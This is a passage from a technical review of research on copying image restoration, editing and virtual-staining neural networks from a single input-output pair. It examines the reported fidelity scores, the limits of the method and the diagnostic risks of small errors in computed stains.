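| Denoising | SCUNetG | Kodak24 | 29.54 | 34.87 | 36.98 |
| Denoising | SCUNetG | CBSD68 | 26.12 | 28.11 | – |
| Defocus deblurring | Uformer | BSD | 38.58 | 45.23 | – |
| Defocus deblurring | Restormer | BSD | 37.56 | 42.58 | – |

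Of the 27 combinations of model and collection, the surrogates passed the threshold in 16 with a 128 × 128 example and in 24 with a 320 × 480 one. With a 512 × 512 example, they passed in all 15 combinations that the researchers could test. One of the closest copies, the EDSR surrogate, reached 48.47 dB, which means its outputs differed from the victim's by an RMSE of less than one grey level.

The paper overstates its results when it says that copying is "always successful" in the non-blind setting. SCUNet's near miss at 34.13 dB is minor, but SCUNetG on CBSD68 is a clear failure, with an RMSE of 10 grey levels. SCUNetG has nearly the same design as SCUNet, but its training included an adversarial loss.

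The result for SwinIR on Urban100, a collection of photographs of buildings, is doubtful. The first version of Spingarn Eliezer and Michaeli's work gave 35.98, 39.75 and 48.90 dB for the three sizes, compared with 24.44, 31.17 and 34.55 dB later. The supplement published in 2026 again gives 39.75 dB, as the undefended baseline in tests of defences. These baselines are labelled as results for 256 × 256 examples, but 15 of the 27 are identical to the 320 × 480 results, so the label may be wrong. For every other combination, the two sets of figures are within 2 dB. If 39.75 dB is correct, copying failed in only two cases at the middle size.

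For super-resolution, the example sizes presumably refer to the enlarged picture. The photographs in BSD100, another of the test collections, are only 481 × 321 pixels before shrinking, so versions a quarter as wide and high are too small for a 128 × 128 crop. If the sizes do refer to the enlarged picture, the smallest example has an input of 32 × 32 pixels.

The scores would be easier to judge alongside a measure of how close an untrained method comes to each victim. For denoising, returning the noisy photograph unchanged would score about 20 dB, so the surrogates clearly learned a great deal. The margin is smaller for super-resolution. In standard benchmarks on BSD100, bicubic interpolation scores about 26 dB and SRCNN about 27 dB against the correct images. If SRCNN's output is close to the average of the plausible sharp images, bicubic interpolation would score about 33 dB against SRCNN's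 output. That would be higher than the 29.32 dB reached by the SRCNN surrogate trained on a 128 × 128 example from BSD100, and only slightly below the threshold. Scores in the mid-30s are therefore less convincing evidence of copying for weak super-resolution models than for denoisers, but scores above 40 dB are strong evidence for both.

The deblurring scores are high even with small examples. This may be because undoing a known blur with almost no noise is close to applying a fixed linear filter, which is the case the theorem covers.

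### Why one image is enough to copy but not to train

If one picture contains 130,500 training windows, it should seemingly also be enough to train a restorer from scratch. Spingarn and Michaeli explain the difference with a cubic polynomial, which has four coefficients. Four exact points determine a cubic completely. Suppose the victim model is $f(x) = x^3 - 2x + 1$ and the attacker sees its values at four inputs:

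| $x$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

No other cubic passes through these points, so the attacker can calculate the victim's value anywhere else. At $x = 3$, for example,

$$f(3) = 4f(2) - 6f(1) + 4f(0) - f(-1) = 20 - 0 + 4 - 2 = 22,$$

which is correct.

The victim's owner had a harder problem than the attacker because they had to learn from measurements of the true function with random errors, $y_i = f_{\text{true}}(x_i) + n_i$. If each error has standard deviation $s$, applying the same formula to four noisy measurements gives an error at $x=3$ with standard deviation $s\sqrt{4^2+6^2+4^2+1^2} \approx 8.3s$. More measurements reduce this error, but no finite number removes it. The attacker only wants to copy the owner's imperfect estimate of the true function, which the model returns without noise.

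Restoration has the same structure. The owner's training targets are clean pixels, which contain an unpredictable part, while the victim's outputs have only rounding errors. With an invented RMSE of 12 grey levels for the unpredictable part and an RMSE of 0.29 for rounding, the owner would have to average about $(12/0.29)^2 \approx 1{,}700$ independent clean pixels to get a target as precise as a single pixel from the victim. A network shares information between similar windows instead of averaging each one separately, but the calculation shows why the owner may need thousands of images where the attacker needs one.

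The analogy with a cubic is imperfect because four points determine a cubic's four coefficients, whereas a deep restorer has more weights than the example has output values. The absence of noise explains why each window is more useful to the attacker, but not how training the surrogate avoids the many wrong functions that also fit the pair.

Spingarn and Michaeli's comparison with models trained from scratch on the same one to three images supports this explanation. They tested four restorers and averaged the results over ten random choices of examples. The surrogates came close to the victim when measured against the correct images, even though the victim had learned from a very large training set. The models trained from scratch did much worse. Both used the same input images and architecture, so the surrogates' better training targets are the most likely cause.

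The size of that advantage depends on how well someone trains from scratch. *One-Shot Image Restoration* (Pereg, 2024) presents a patch-based method that learns deblurring and super-resolution from a single degraded image and its correct version, with no victim model, and reports much better generalization from so little data. Neither study compares this method with a surrogate trained on the same picture, so it is unclear how much of the gap it would close.

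An attacker can also use more than one clean photograph. For a denoiser with a known noise level, they could train a good model on public pictures without copying an existing one. A single pair from the victim model is most useful when training pairs are expensive, as in virtual staining, or when the attacker wants to reproduce the behaviour of a particular model.

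## Which image models are harder to copy

Spingarn and Michaeli's single-pair copies of non-blind restorers were mostly successful, but their copies of blind restorers were much less faithful.

### When the degradation varies

Spingarn and Michaeli ran the same main tests in both settings. The table gives the number of combinations of model and photo collection in which the surrogate passed the 34.15 dB threshold.

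| Example size | Non-blind | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 16 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| 320 × 480 | 24 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| 512 × 512 | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

With a 320 × 480 example, fidelity averaged 37.3 dB in the non-blind tests and 31.7 dB in the blind tests, where the error was nearly twice as large.

A simple denoiser shows why one pair may not be enough. Suppose it looks at how far each pixel deviates from the average of its surroundings and shrinks that deviation. If the clean deviations have variance $v$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the best factor to multiply by is

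$$\frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}.$$

With $v = 20^2$, the factor is 0.8 for noise with a standard deviation of 10 and 0.2 for noise of 40. A blind denoiser estimates the noise from the picture and adjusts the factor accordingly. If an attacker's only example has noise of 10, a surrogate that always multiplies by 0.8 fits it perfectly. On a picture with noise of 40, however, the surrogate's output would differ from the victim's by an RMSE of about 27 grey levels, which is a PSNR below 20 dB. The surrogate has learned only how the victim treats noise of 10, because the example doesn't show how the factor depends on the noise.

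Real models probably don't separate their modes this cleanly, since larger examples helped a lot. A restorer that estimates the noise from a small window may treat a rough brick wall somewhat like a noisier patch of sky, so a varied picture can reveal part of the general rule.

All three successes with a 320 × 480 example came from DIV2K, where the blind test used the collection's own "unknown" downsampling. If that downsampling was the same for every photograph, the test was closer to the non-blind setting. Outside DIV2K, none of the 22 combinations passed at that size, and six of ten passed with a 512 × 512 example.

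Spingarn and Michaeli tested motion deblurring and deraining only as blind tasks, because blur and rain streaks differ between pictures. With a 512 × 512 example, all four motion deblurring surrogates passed, scoring between 36.49 and 38.23 dB, but only two of the six deraining combinations did. The surrogate of Restormer reached 35.91 dB on Rain100L, which has light rain, but 28.99 dB on Rain100H, which has heavy rain. Spingarn and Michaeli still list the Rain100H result among their successful copies.

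### Severe degradation in real photographs

In a harder set of tests, Spingarn and Michaeli used photographs with real degradations that differ drastically. They trained surrogates on 1, 10, 20 or all of the available 128 × 128 pixel crops. The table gives fidelity in decibels for six of the 16 combinations.

| Task | Victim model | Photographs | 1 crop | 10 crops | 20 crops | All crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
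| Super-resolution | SRGAN | RealSRSet | 22.38 | 26.57 | 32.54 | 38.54 |
| Denoising | Restormer | RN15 | 26.54 | 27.13 | 29.07 | 33.54 |
| Denoising | SCUNetG | Real3 and Real9 | 29.54 | 33.54 | 36.07 | 37.58 |
| Defocus deblurring | Uformer | DPDD | 26.54 | 28.56 | 29.09 | 35.15 |
| Motion deblurring | Restormer | GoPro | 22.35 | 24.56 | 28.31 | 31.59 |
| Motion deblurring | Uformer | GoPro | 26.11 | 27.35 | 29.79 | 32.54 |

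None of the 16 surrogates passed the threshold with one or ten crops. Two passed with 20, and ten passed with all of them.

GoPro was the most difficult dataset because it contains fast motion, and the direction and length of the blur change between pictures. The Restormer surrogate's error fell from about 19 grey levels with one crop to 10 with 20 crops and 7 with all 1,050, which is still above the threshold of 5. A shortage of pixels doesn't fully explain this error, since 20 crops contain more pixels than the single 512 × 512 picture that was enough to copy Restormer at 37.01 dB on a dataset with milder motion blur.

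The small crops may also have made copying harder. A long blur spreads each point over a wide area, so the victim has to combine information from further away, and a 128 × 128 crop fits few wide windows. Surrogates also tended to have smaller effective receptive fields than their victims, and this tendency was stronger in the blind tests.

An attacker with API access could do better than these results suggest because, unlike someone who has only published examples, they can choose the inputs. GoPro frames measure 1280 × 720 pixels, so 19 full frames contain about as many pixels as all 1,050 crops together. The attacker could send whole frames and choose them to include many kinds of blur. For denoising, they could add different amounts of noise to different parts of one picture.

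The denoising test set seems to include the pictures that supplied the training crops, since Spingarn and Michaeli describe it as the union of the three collections, 27 pictures in all. If so, the scores with many crops partly measure how well the surrogates reproduced their own training data.

### Adversarial training

SCUNet and SCUNetG differ mainly in that SCUNetG was trained with perceptual and adversarial losses, so they are the best pair for testing whether such training makes a restoration model harder to copy. The table gives the fidelity of their surrogates in decibels.

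| Photographs | Example size | SCUNet, non-blind | SCUNetG, non-blind | SCUNet, blind | SCUNetG, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBSD68 | 128 × 128 | 32.32 | 26.12 | 28.17 | 24.26 |
| CBSD68 | 320 × 480 | 34.13 | 28.11 | 32.09 | 29.78 |
| Kodak24 | 128 × 128 | 34.19 | 29.54 | 30.80 | 25.54 |
| Kodak24 | 320 × 480 | 36.87 | 34.87 | 32.47 | 29.48 |
| Kodak24 | 512 × 512 | 38.51 | 36.98 | 35.14 | 32.17 |

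SCUNetG was harder to copy in all ten comparisons, by 1.5 to 6.2 dB. The two versions of the nuclear stain model differed in the same direction.

Spingarn and Michaeli suggest that the cause is a mathematical tradeoff. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, proved that a deterministic restorer with realistic outputs has to react sharply to small changes in its input. They measure this sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant, the smallest $K$ for which

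$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\| \le K\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. Their theorem applies whenever the degradation destroys information. It compares two distributions: real pairs of a clean image $y$ and its degraded version $x$, and pairs of the restorer's output $f(x)$ and the same $x$. If $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between them (roughly, how far one would have to move the first distribution to turn it into the second), then

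$$K \ge \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}} - m_2,$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are positive constants that depend on the problem. As the outputs become more realistic and more consistent with the inputs, $W$ approaches zero and $K$ has to grow without limit.

For example, suppose a pixel's true value is equally likely to be 50 or 150, whatever the input. A restorer trained with L2 loss always returns 100, which is stable but unrealistic. A realistic deterministic restorer has to return 50 for half the inputs and 150 for the other half, so it must choose based on input details unrelated to the true value, such as the exact noise pattern. For the input-output pairs to look real, both values must also occur among nearly identical inputs. If two inputs a distance of 2 apart give 50 and 150, the Lipschitz constant $K$ is at least 50. If they are only 0.2 apart, $K$ is at least 500.

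Ohayon and colleagues tested 14 super-resolution models by changing each input pixel by at most one grey level, choosing the changes that would alter the output most. The outputs of more realistic models generally changed more, although the main plots leave out models that were far from this trend. In another experiment, they made barely visible changes to small, noisy pictures of faces and restored them with GFPGAN, which produces realistic faces. The changes raised the share of restored faces that a classifier labelled as female from 63.3% to 72.2%. The attack had little effect on a network trained on the same data with L1 loss, whose share fell from 59.1% to 56.9%.

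A model is hard to copy when its output changes both sharply and irregularly, so that one example reveals little about similar inputs. Sharp changes alone aren't enough. The function $f(x) = 1000x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, but two exact points determine a straight line. Non-blind deblurring models, which undo a known blur, also magnify small changes in the input, yet they were among the easiest to copy. A realistic restorer may well switch between 50 and 150 irregularly, but the theorem sets a lower limit only on how sharply the output changes, not on how many examples an attacker needs.

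The super-resolution results also show that adversarial training gives limited protection. SRGAN and BSRGAN both used an adversarial loss, and BSRGAN was one of the models that Ohayon and colleagues tested. In the non-blind setting with a 320 × 480 example, the surrogates of both models passed the threshold on all three photo collections. They averaged 36.92 dB for SRGAN and 37.94 dB for BSRGAN, compared with 37.38 dB for SRCNN and 39.33 dB for EDSR, both of which used only distortion losses.

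On Urban100, enlarging the example from 320 × 480 to 512 × 512 raised the fidelity of the EDSR surrogate from 41.15 to 47.94 dB, while the SRGAN surrogate's stayed about the same (37.85 and 37.54 dB). However, the non-blind gap between SCUNet and SCUNetG on Kodak24 narrowed as the example grew. In the tests with severe degradation, the SRGAN surrogate had the highest fidelity, at 38.54 dB.

Adversarial training therefore seems to make copying somewhat harder, though how much depends on the task and the model. A cleaner test would compare BSRGAN with BSRNet, the same model trained without the adversarial loss, but Spingarn and Michaeli didn't copy BSRNet.

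### Choosing the example image

The choice of example image can matter as much as the victim's training loss. Spingarn and Michaeli tried 68 example images from CBSD68 when copying SCUNet, and 63 of them produced a surrogate above the threshold. They then examined the images' entropy and similarity. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode a patch, and is high when a patch contains many different values. Similarity is the average correlation between patches, and is high when the image is repetitive.

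The best examples had high entropy and low similarity, and their surrogates differed from the victim by an RMSE of less than 3. A picture of an aeroplane among bluish-grey clouds, with low entropy and high similarity, produced a surrogate that failed on colours missing from the picture. A uniform image with added noise produced a surrogate that handled that image well but not ordinary photographs.

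SCUNet had 63 successes even though its average on the same collection was 34.13 dB, just below the threshold. A few bad examples may have pulled the average down. For instance, nine surrogates at 35 dB and one at 26 dB would average 34.1 dB, though nine of the ten would pass. The two tests may also have used different example sizes. An attacker who can choose the example may therefore have better prospects than the averages suggest.

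The example can come from a different dataset than the images the surrogate will later process. Spingarn and Michaeli tested this with four super-resolution models and four denoisers, and the surrogates passed in 23 of 24 combinations. The exception was the SRGAN surrogate, which reached 33.87 dB on DIV2K with an example from Urban100. Urban100's images may be less informative because its buildings have repeated windows and straight lines. The supplement also has a table for BSRGAN, but it is probably a mistake because its four scores are identical to those for SRCNN in the main paper.

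These results cast further doubt on the low score of 31.17 dB for SwinIR when both the example and the test pictures came from Urban100. A SwinIR surrogate made from an Urban100 example reached 37.72 dB on DIV2K, and one made from a DIV2K example reached 38.36 dB on Urban100.

All these collections contain ordinary photographs, so the domain shift was mild, probably smaller than the difference between living horses and the sculptures in Mi and colleagues' queries.

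### Surrogates with a different architecture

Spingarn and Michaeli's figures only weakly support their claim that a mismatch between the victim's and surrogate's architectures typically has only a "marginal effect" on restoration models. The table compares 12 mismatched pairs with surrogates that had the victim's architecture, using 320 × 480 examples from BSD100 for super-resolution and from CBSD68 for denoising.

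| Task | Victim model | Surrogate | Mismatched | Same architecture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-resolution | SRGAN | EDSR | 32.86 | 37.05 | −4.19 |
| Super-resolution | SRCNN | EDSR | 41.46 | 36.12 | +5.34 |
| Super-resolution | EDSR | SwinIR | 35.05 | 37.98 | −2.93 |
| Super-resolution | EDSR | SRCNN | 31.84 | 37.98 | −6.14 |
| Super-resolution | SwinIR | EDSR | 37.54 | 38.79 | −1.25 |
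| Super-resolution | SwinIR | SRGAN | 29.84 | 38.79 | −8.95 |
| Super-resolution | SwinIR | SRCNN | 34.65 | 38.79 | −4.14 |
| Denoising | DnCNN | SwinIR | 35.17 | 36.08 | −0.91 |
| Denoising | SwinIR | DnCNN | 31.87 | 38.97 | −7.10 |
| Denoising | SwinIR | SCUNet | 34.91 | 38.97 | −4.06 |
| Denoising | Restormer | SwinIR | 35.88 | 38.05 | −2.17 |
| Denoising | SCUNet | Restormer | 34.86 | 34.13 | +0.73 |

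Four of the 12 mismatched surrogates fell below the threshold, and the mismatch reduced fidelity by an average of 3 dB. In three of the four failures, the surrogate was a relatively simple convolutional network and the victim was EDSR or SwinIR. In the fourth, the victim was SRGAN, which is trained with an adversarial loss. SRCNN, the smallest of the networks, copied SwinIR better than the SRGAN architecture did, so simplicity doesn't fully explain the failures. Each mismatched score seems to come from one randomly chosen example, whereas the other scores are averages over ten.

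The results show that a transformer can copy a convolutional network and that a convolutional network can copy a transformer. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture could train several surrogates on part of the example and keep the one that does best on the rest. Training takes minutes, so this would add little time to the attack.

### Models with random outputs

A diffusion restorer usually starts from random noise, so it can return a different picture each time it processes the same input. Write its output as $f(x,z)$, where $z$ stands for the random numbers drawn in one run, and let $\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_z f(x,z)$ be its average output. For a surrogate $g$ without randomness of its own, the L2 loss splits into two parts:

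$$\mathbb{E}_z\|g(x)-f(x,z)\|^2 = \|g(x)-\bar f(x)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_z\|f(x,z)-\bar f(x)\|^2.$$

The surrogate can reduce only the first part, so its best output is the average. If the victim sets a pixel to 50 or 150 equally often, the surrogate learns 100, a value the victim never produces. Across a whole image, this averaging blurs sharp textures. An L1 loss wouldn't reliably fix this, because every value between 50 and 150 has the same average error of 50.

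PSNR would be misleading here because the blurry surrogate would score 3 dB higher than an exact copy of the victim that draws its own random numbers. The surrogate's output of 100 is always 50 levels from the victim's, which corresponds to 14.2 dB. Two runs of the victim match half the time and differ by 100 levels otherwise, which gives an RMSE of 70.7, or 11.1 dB.

The surrogate could still be useful. If the victim samples clean images in proportion to their probability given the input, its average output is the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$, which is also the target of a restorer trained with L2 loss. A surrogate that learned this average would be an accurate but blurry restorer. Ohayon and colleagues explain that, when a degradation destroys information, only a random model that samples this way can be both perfectly realistic and perfectly consistent with its input.

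To copy the sharp pictures, the attacker would have to match the whole distribution of outputs for each input:

$$p\big(g(x,z') \mid x\big) \approx p\big(f(x,z) \mid x\big),$$

where $z'$ is the surrogate's own source of randomness. They could train a diffusion model on the collected pairs, or a GAN whose discriminator sees the input and output together. A single pair shows only one random result for each part of the picture, so the surrogate would have to work out the range of possible results from similar patches elsewhere. Sending the same picture many times would show that range directly, but would need more queries. It is unclear how many pairs would be enough, since none of the restorers that Spingarn and Michaeli copied was a diffusion model.

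### Editors that follow written instructions

Some editors take a written instruction as well as a picture, such as a request to replace a clear sky with storm clouds. The output is $f(x,t,z)$, where $t$ is the instruction. An example of a replaced sky contains almost no information about how the editor would remove a car or translate a sign. An attacker might copy the effect of one fixed instruction, which would be similar to copying a style-transfer model. Copying the whole editor would require examples that cover many instructions.

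Researchers have built large datasets from the outputs of commercial image models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built *GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M* by using OpenAI's image API to regenerate the outputs of three existing datasets. It contains more than 1.5 million sets of an original picture, an instruction and an edited picture. They describe *ShareGPT-4o-Image*, another 2025 dataset, as more than 90,000 samples from GPT-4o, intended to transfer its skills to smaller open models. At Apple, Qian, Bocek-Rivele and colleagues (2025) built *Pico-Banana-400K*, a dataset of about 386,000 examples, by having Google's Nano-Banana edit real photographs. It cost about \$100,000, or roughly 26 cents per example.

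Wang and colleagues used their dataset to train FLUX.1 Kontext, an open editor, and compared it with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, where higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | FLUX.1 Kontext before | After training | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEdit-EN | 6.26 | 7.24 | 7.49 |
| ImgEdit | 3.52 | 3.80 | 4.20 |
| Complex-Edit | 8.49 | 8.78 | 8.76 |
| OmniContext, single subject | 8.20 | 7.99 | 8.95 |

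The trained model came close to GPT-4o on two benchmarks but got slightly worse on OmniContext. The researchers had also added a second text encoder, but this explains little of the gain on GEdit-EN, since training with only the original encoder reached 7.12. A controlled comparison gives clearer evidence that GPT-4o's outputs helped. An older FLUX model scored 4.93 on GEdit-EN when trained on 100,000 examples from one of the existing datasets, and 5.98 when GPT-4o's versions replaced the edited pictures in those examples.

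These results show that an open model can learn a capability from a closed one, which is different from copying its function. A copy should have the same strengths and weaknesses as the original, but the trained FLUX model scored higher than GPT-4o on edits involving motion (7.75 to 5.41) and lower on text in pictures (5.45 to 8.45). The FLUX model was also already a capable editor before the training.

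The way researchers prepare the data reflects the same goal. GPT-4o sometimes interpreted instructions loosely, so Wang and colleagues rewrote about 10% of the instructions in one of the datasets to match its edits. For example, if it had painted a car orange when asked for red, the new instruction would be to paint the car orange. This helps train a model to follow instructions but removes evidence of how GPT-4o responds to the original request. Qian and colleagues had another model grade Nano-Banana's edits and kept only the successful ones as ordinary training examples. They used some of the failures as examples of what to avoid, whereas a faithful copy of Nano-Banana would have to reproduce them.

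Measuring whether a model has copied an editor's function would be difficult, because good edits of the same picture can differ widely pixel by pixel. In *RealRestorer*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used several editors to restore degraded photographs and compared the results with clean versions. GPT-Image-1.5 averaged only 12.89 dB and Nano Banana Pro 20.37 dB. The researchers link these scores to generative models' tendency to add plausible details that differ from the original. A better test would be to give the copy and the closed editor the same pictures and instructions, then check whether their outputs are about as similar to each other as repeated outputs from the closed editor are. Wang and colleagues report benchmark scores but no such comparison.

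Providers also try to restrict this kind of training by contract. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use barred customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, and Google's terms for the Gemini API had a similar restriction. It is less clear how such terms affect someone who never agreed to them but downloads a public dataset.

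## Copying virtual staining and other biomedical image models

Training examples for a virtual staining model cost much more than those for an image-editing model, because someone has to stain real tissue and photograph it under a microscope. If a surrogate can learn from one picture in a published paper, its maker avoids nearly all of that work.

### What virtual staining replaces

Thin slices of tissue are almost transparent, so laboratories dye them before a pathologist examines them. Hematoxylin and eosin (H&E) is the routine stain. Special stains bring out particular structures. Masson's trichrome shows connective tissue, while periodic acid–Schiff (PAS) and Jones silver show basement membranes, such as the thin sheets around the kidney's tubules. *Deep learning-based virtual histology staining using autofluorescence of label-free tissue* (Rivenson, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports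 that H&E staining takes about 45 minutes and costs \$2 to \$5 per section. Masson's trichrome and Jones take two to three hours and cost \$16 to \$35 or more.

One virtual staining model uses the faint glow that some natural molecules in unstained tissue give off under near-ultraviolet light. The network turns an image of that glow into an image of how the tissue would look if stained. It takes 0.59 seconds to process a field 0.33 mm across.

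Most of the effort went into making the training pairs, which was slow. The researchers photographed each unstained section, soaked the slide for about 48 hours to loosen its coverslip, stained the tissue and photographed it again with a different microscope. Software then found the matching region in the second photograph, corrected a rotation of a degree or two, and stretched the picture locally until the two images lined up. Staining sometimes destroyed or deformed part of the tissue, so they discarded pairs that no longer matched. Training one of the networks took about 13 hours on a desktop computer.

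*Deep learning-based transformation of H&E stained tissues into special stains* (de Haan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that computes the three special stains from an H&E slide. Training pairs for this task are even harder to get. A section can generally take only one stain, as the review *Deep learning-enabled virtual histological staining of biological samples* explains, and the neighbouring section contains slightly different tissue. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained other networks to compute both H&E and a special stain from the same unstained section, and used the computed images as training pairs. This gave them 1,013 perfectly aligned pairs from ten tissue sections. They also trained eight networks to imitate the H&E colours of other laboratories, so that the model would work on slides from elsewhere.

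Other projects used far more pairs. Rana, Lowe and colleagues (2020), in *Use of Deep Learning to Develop and Analyze Computational Hematoxylin and Eosin*, used about 87,000 aligned pairs of image patches from prostate biopsies.

Testing also takes experts' time. In de Haan and colleagues' main study, three kidney pathologists each diagnosed 58 patients three times, making 522 diagnoses in total, and a fourth pathologist compared the results.

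Companies now sell this technology. Pictor Labs, a spin-off from the UCLA laboratory behind both staining models, raised \$30 million in one funding round, according to UCLA Technology Development Group's *Pictor Labs Secures \$30 Million to Advance AI-Driven Virtual Tissue Staining*. In March 2026, Pictor Labs (2026) announced a machine that runs its models inside a customer's laboratory. R&D World reported that the hardware is an NVIDIA desktop computer that sells for \$4,699. It also asked Pictor Labs executives whether they were pursuing clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which suggests the company didn't yet have it.

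The machine doesn't need a continuous internet connection, so a customer could run many slides without the company seeing them, unless the software keeps count. That customer could collect far more image pairs than a published paper contains.

### Copying from figures and web pages

In their biomedical tests, Spingarn and Michaeli took each input-output pair from a paper, its online repository or a company's website, without sending any queries. The table lists most of the cases.

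| What the victim model does | Source of the pair | Example size |
|---|---|---|
| Marks cell nuclei in fluorescence images | Visiopharm's website | 350 × 700 |
| Marks tumours | Visiopharm's website | 350 × 700 |
| Marks microglia (immune cells) in brain sections | Figure in a paper about DeePathology's software | 512 × 512 |
| Converts H&E to Jones, Masson's trichrome or PAS | De Haan and colleagues' repository | 256 × 256 |
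| Predicts collagen fibres from H&E | Figure in a paper | 320 × 320 |
| Marks cancerous tissue in H&E images | Figure in a paper | 512 × 512 |

They also copied a model for Raman histology, which separates chemical signals in laser-microscope images of tissue. They again took the image pair from a figure and tested the surrogate on other parts of the same figure.

The surrogate was a U-Net in every main test. Spingarn and Michaeli report that the surrogates' and victims' outputs were barely distinguishable, with all PSNRs between them above 31 dB. The averages were 35.58 dB for Masson's trichrome and 34.69 dB for PAS. For the collagen and Raman models, they also tried DnCNN and SwinIR as surrogates and found similar results, though their evidence for this is a set of sample pictures.

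The stain results are striking because the surrogate had so little data. De Haan and colleagues' training images contained about 513 million pixels, roughly 7,800 times as many as a single 256 × 256 example.

The scores are also surprising because adversarial training generally makes a model harder to copy, and the adversarial term made up about 99% of de Haan and colleagues' training loss. Perhaps the task required few invented details, since an H&E picture already shows where the cells and fibres are and much of the conversion consists of recolouring them. De Haan and colleagues describe Masson's trichrome as relatively similar to H&E, while PAS and Jones need larger structural changes, which is consistent with the slightly higher score for the trichrome surrogate. Blank glass may also have raised the scores. If half of a test image is empty and both models leave it white, the PSNR is 3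 dB higher than it would be for the tissue alone.

### Predicting nuclei from actin

Spingarn and Michaeli trained two of the nuclear stain models themselves, so they could also compare those models' surrogates with the real stain. Both victims were U-Nets that work from a stain for actin, a protein in the cell's skeleton, and each surrogate was trained on a single 512 × 512 example. The Pix2Pix model's surrogate differed from its victim about twice as much as the L2-trained model's surrogate did (28.56 dB compared with 34.56 dB, or an RMSE of 9.5 grey levels compared with 4.8). Yet when compared with the real stain, the Pix2Pix surrogate scored 1.27 dB below its victim, a slightly smaller loss than the L2 surrogate's 1.57 dB. This is probably because the Pix2Pix victim's output had some sharp details in the wrong places, and blurring them makes the surrogate less like the victim without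 making it much less accurate.

A biologist would probably care more whether the surrogate finds the same number of nuclei, and of the right size, which these scores don't measure. Actin is also only indirect evidence of where a nucleus is, so this task may require the model to infer more than recolouring an H&E slide does. That could explain why adversarial training seems to have mattered more here than for the special stains.

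### Testing on the same slide

For some models, Spingarn and Michaeli had only one published pair, so they trained the surrogate on one half of the image and tested it on the other. Because the two halves share a patient, stain batch, microscope and focus, a high score shows that the surrogate learned what the victim did to that piece of tissue, but it is weak evidence that the surrogate would match the victim on a slide from another hospital.

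The special-stain test was somewhat better because the repository had ten examples, which left at most nine for testing. But all ten are kidney biopsies from the same project. De Haan and colleagues warn that even their own model works only with slides from a few institutions and one model of scanner, and would need more data to handle others.

H&E colours vary between laboratories, and even between slides from the same laboratory, which makes the task similar to blind restoration. The victim was trained on eight extra colour styles to make its results consistent. A surrogate trained on one pinkish slide might reproduce the victim's outputs well on similar slides but give the wrong colours on a more purple one. Spingarn and Michaeli didn't test this.

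The example may also have been too small to show much of the kidney. At 20× magnification, where a pixel usually covers about half a micrometre, a 256 × 256 picture is about 0.13 mm across, smaller than a typical glomerulus, one of the round filters that pathologists examine for kidney disease. The surrogate would have been trained on many cells and membranes, but probably on few of the changes that different diseases cause.

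The 31 dB floor is also a weak standard, because it corresponds to an RMSE of 7.2 grey levels, while the researchers' own threshold for copying a restoration model is 5. The averages for Masson's trichrome and PAS do meet that stricter threshold.

PSNR is especially hard to interpret for the models that mark nuclei or tumours, because it depends on the display colours as well as on the model's decisions. Suppose a surrogate reaches 31 dB on a 350 × 350 half of one of Visiopharm's examples. If the output is a black-and-white mask, about 97 pixels can be wrong, roughly the area of one nucleus 11 pixels across. If the output marks nuclei in a colour 60 levels from the background, about 1,760 pixels can be wrong, or 18 such nuclei.

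A better measure would be the Dice score, which compares the areas $A$ and $B$ that two models mark:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

It is 1 when the areas are identical and 0 when they don't overlap, whatever colours the software uses. For a tool that counts cells, the researchers could also have compared the counts.

### Small errors that change a diagnosis

De Haan and colleagues found two cases in which small colour errors probably misled pathologists. In a patient with thrombotic microangiopathy, a disease that blocks small blood vessels, the computed PAS stain showed clots in greyish yellow instead of pinkish red. In a patient with amyloidosis, abnormal protein deposits looked too dark in the computed Jones stain. In each case, two of the three pathologists still made diagnoses consistent with their earlier ones.

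Such an error can be almost invisible to PSNR. Imagine that a surrogate matches its victim perfectly on a 256 × 256 tile, except for a clot of 20 × 20 pixels whose colour is off by 60 levels in every channel. The clot covers 0.61% of the tile, so

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{0.0061 \times 60^2} \approx 4.7, \qquad \text{PSNR} \approx 34.7 \text{ dB}.$$

The surrogate passes the threshold, and its score equals the PAS surrogate's average. If it instead made the whole tile 8 levels brighter, the PSNR would be 30.1 dB and it would fail, although the pathologist could probably read the slide just as well.

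Thin structures cause the same problem. When de Haan and colleagues tried CycleGAN for comparison, it incorrectly rendered the tubules' basement membranes and brush borders (a fringe on their inner surface). They call this a very significant error, because pathologists use the PAS and Jones stains to examine the basement membranes.

Comparing virtually stained images with real stained tissue is also difficult. Rivenson and colleagues point out that chemical staining changes the tissue, and that their two microscopes sometimes focused at different depths. A virtual stain can therefore score lower because of harmless differences. For the special stains that Spingarn and Michaeli copied, the chemically stained images in the repository came from neighbouring sections, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison would mean little.

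De Haan and colleagues' main study compared diagnoses instead. Each pathologist first saw only the H&E slides, then the same slides with computed special stains, and finally the H&E slides with chemical special stains from neighbouring sections. More than three weeks passed between rounds. A fourth pathologist judged whether each later diagnosis improved on the H&E-only diagnosis, was consistent with it, or was discordant. A discordant rating counted against the extra stains.

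| Extra stains | Improved | Consistent | Discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed | 22.4% | 66.1% | 11.5% |
| Chemical | 25.8% | 66.6% | 7.4% |

The computed stains improved diagnoses more often than they worsened them. All three pathologists did somewhat better with the chemical stains, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only 58 patients, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and de Haan and colleagues call it a proof of concept that needs larger trials. Some of the discordant diagnoses came from pathologists' errors rather than from the images.

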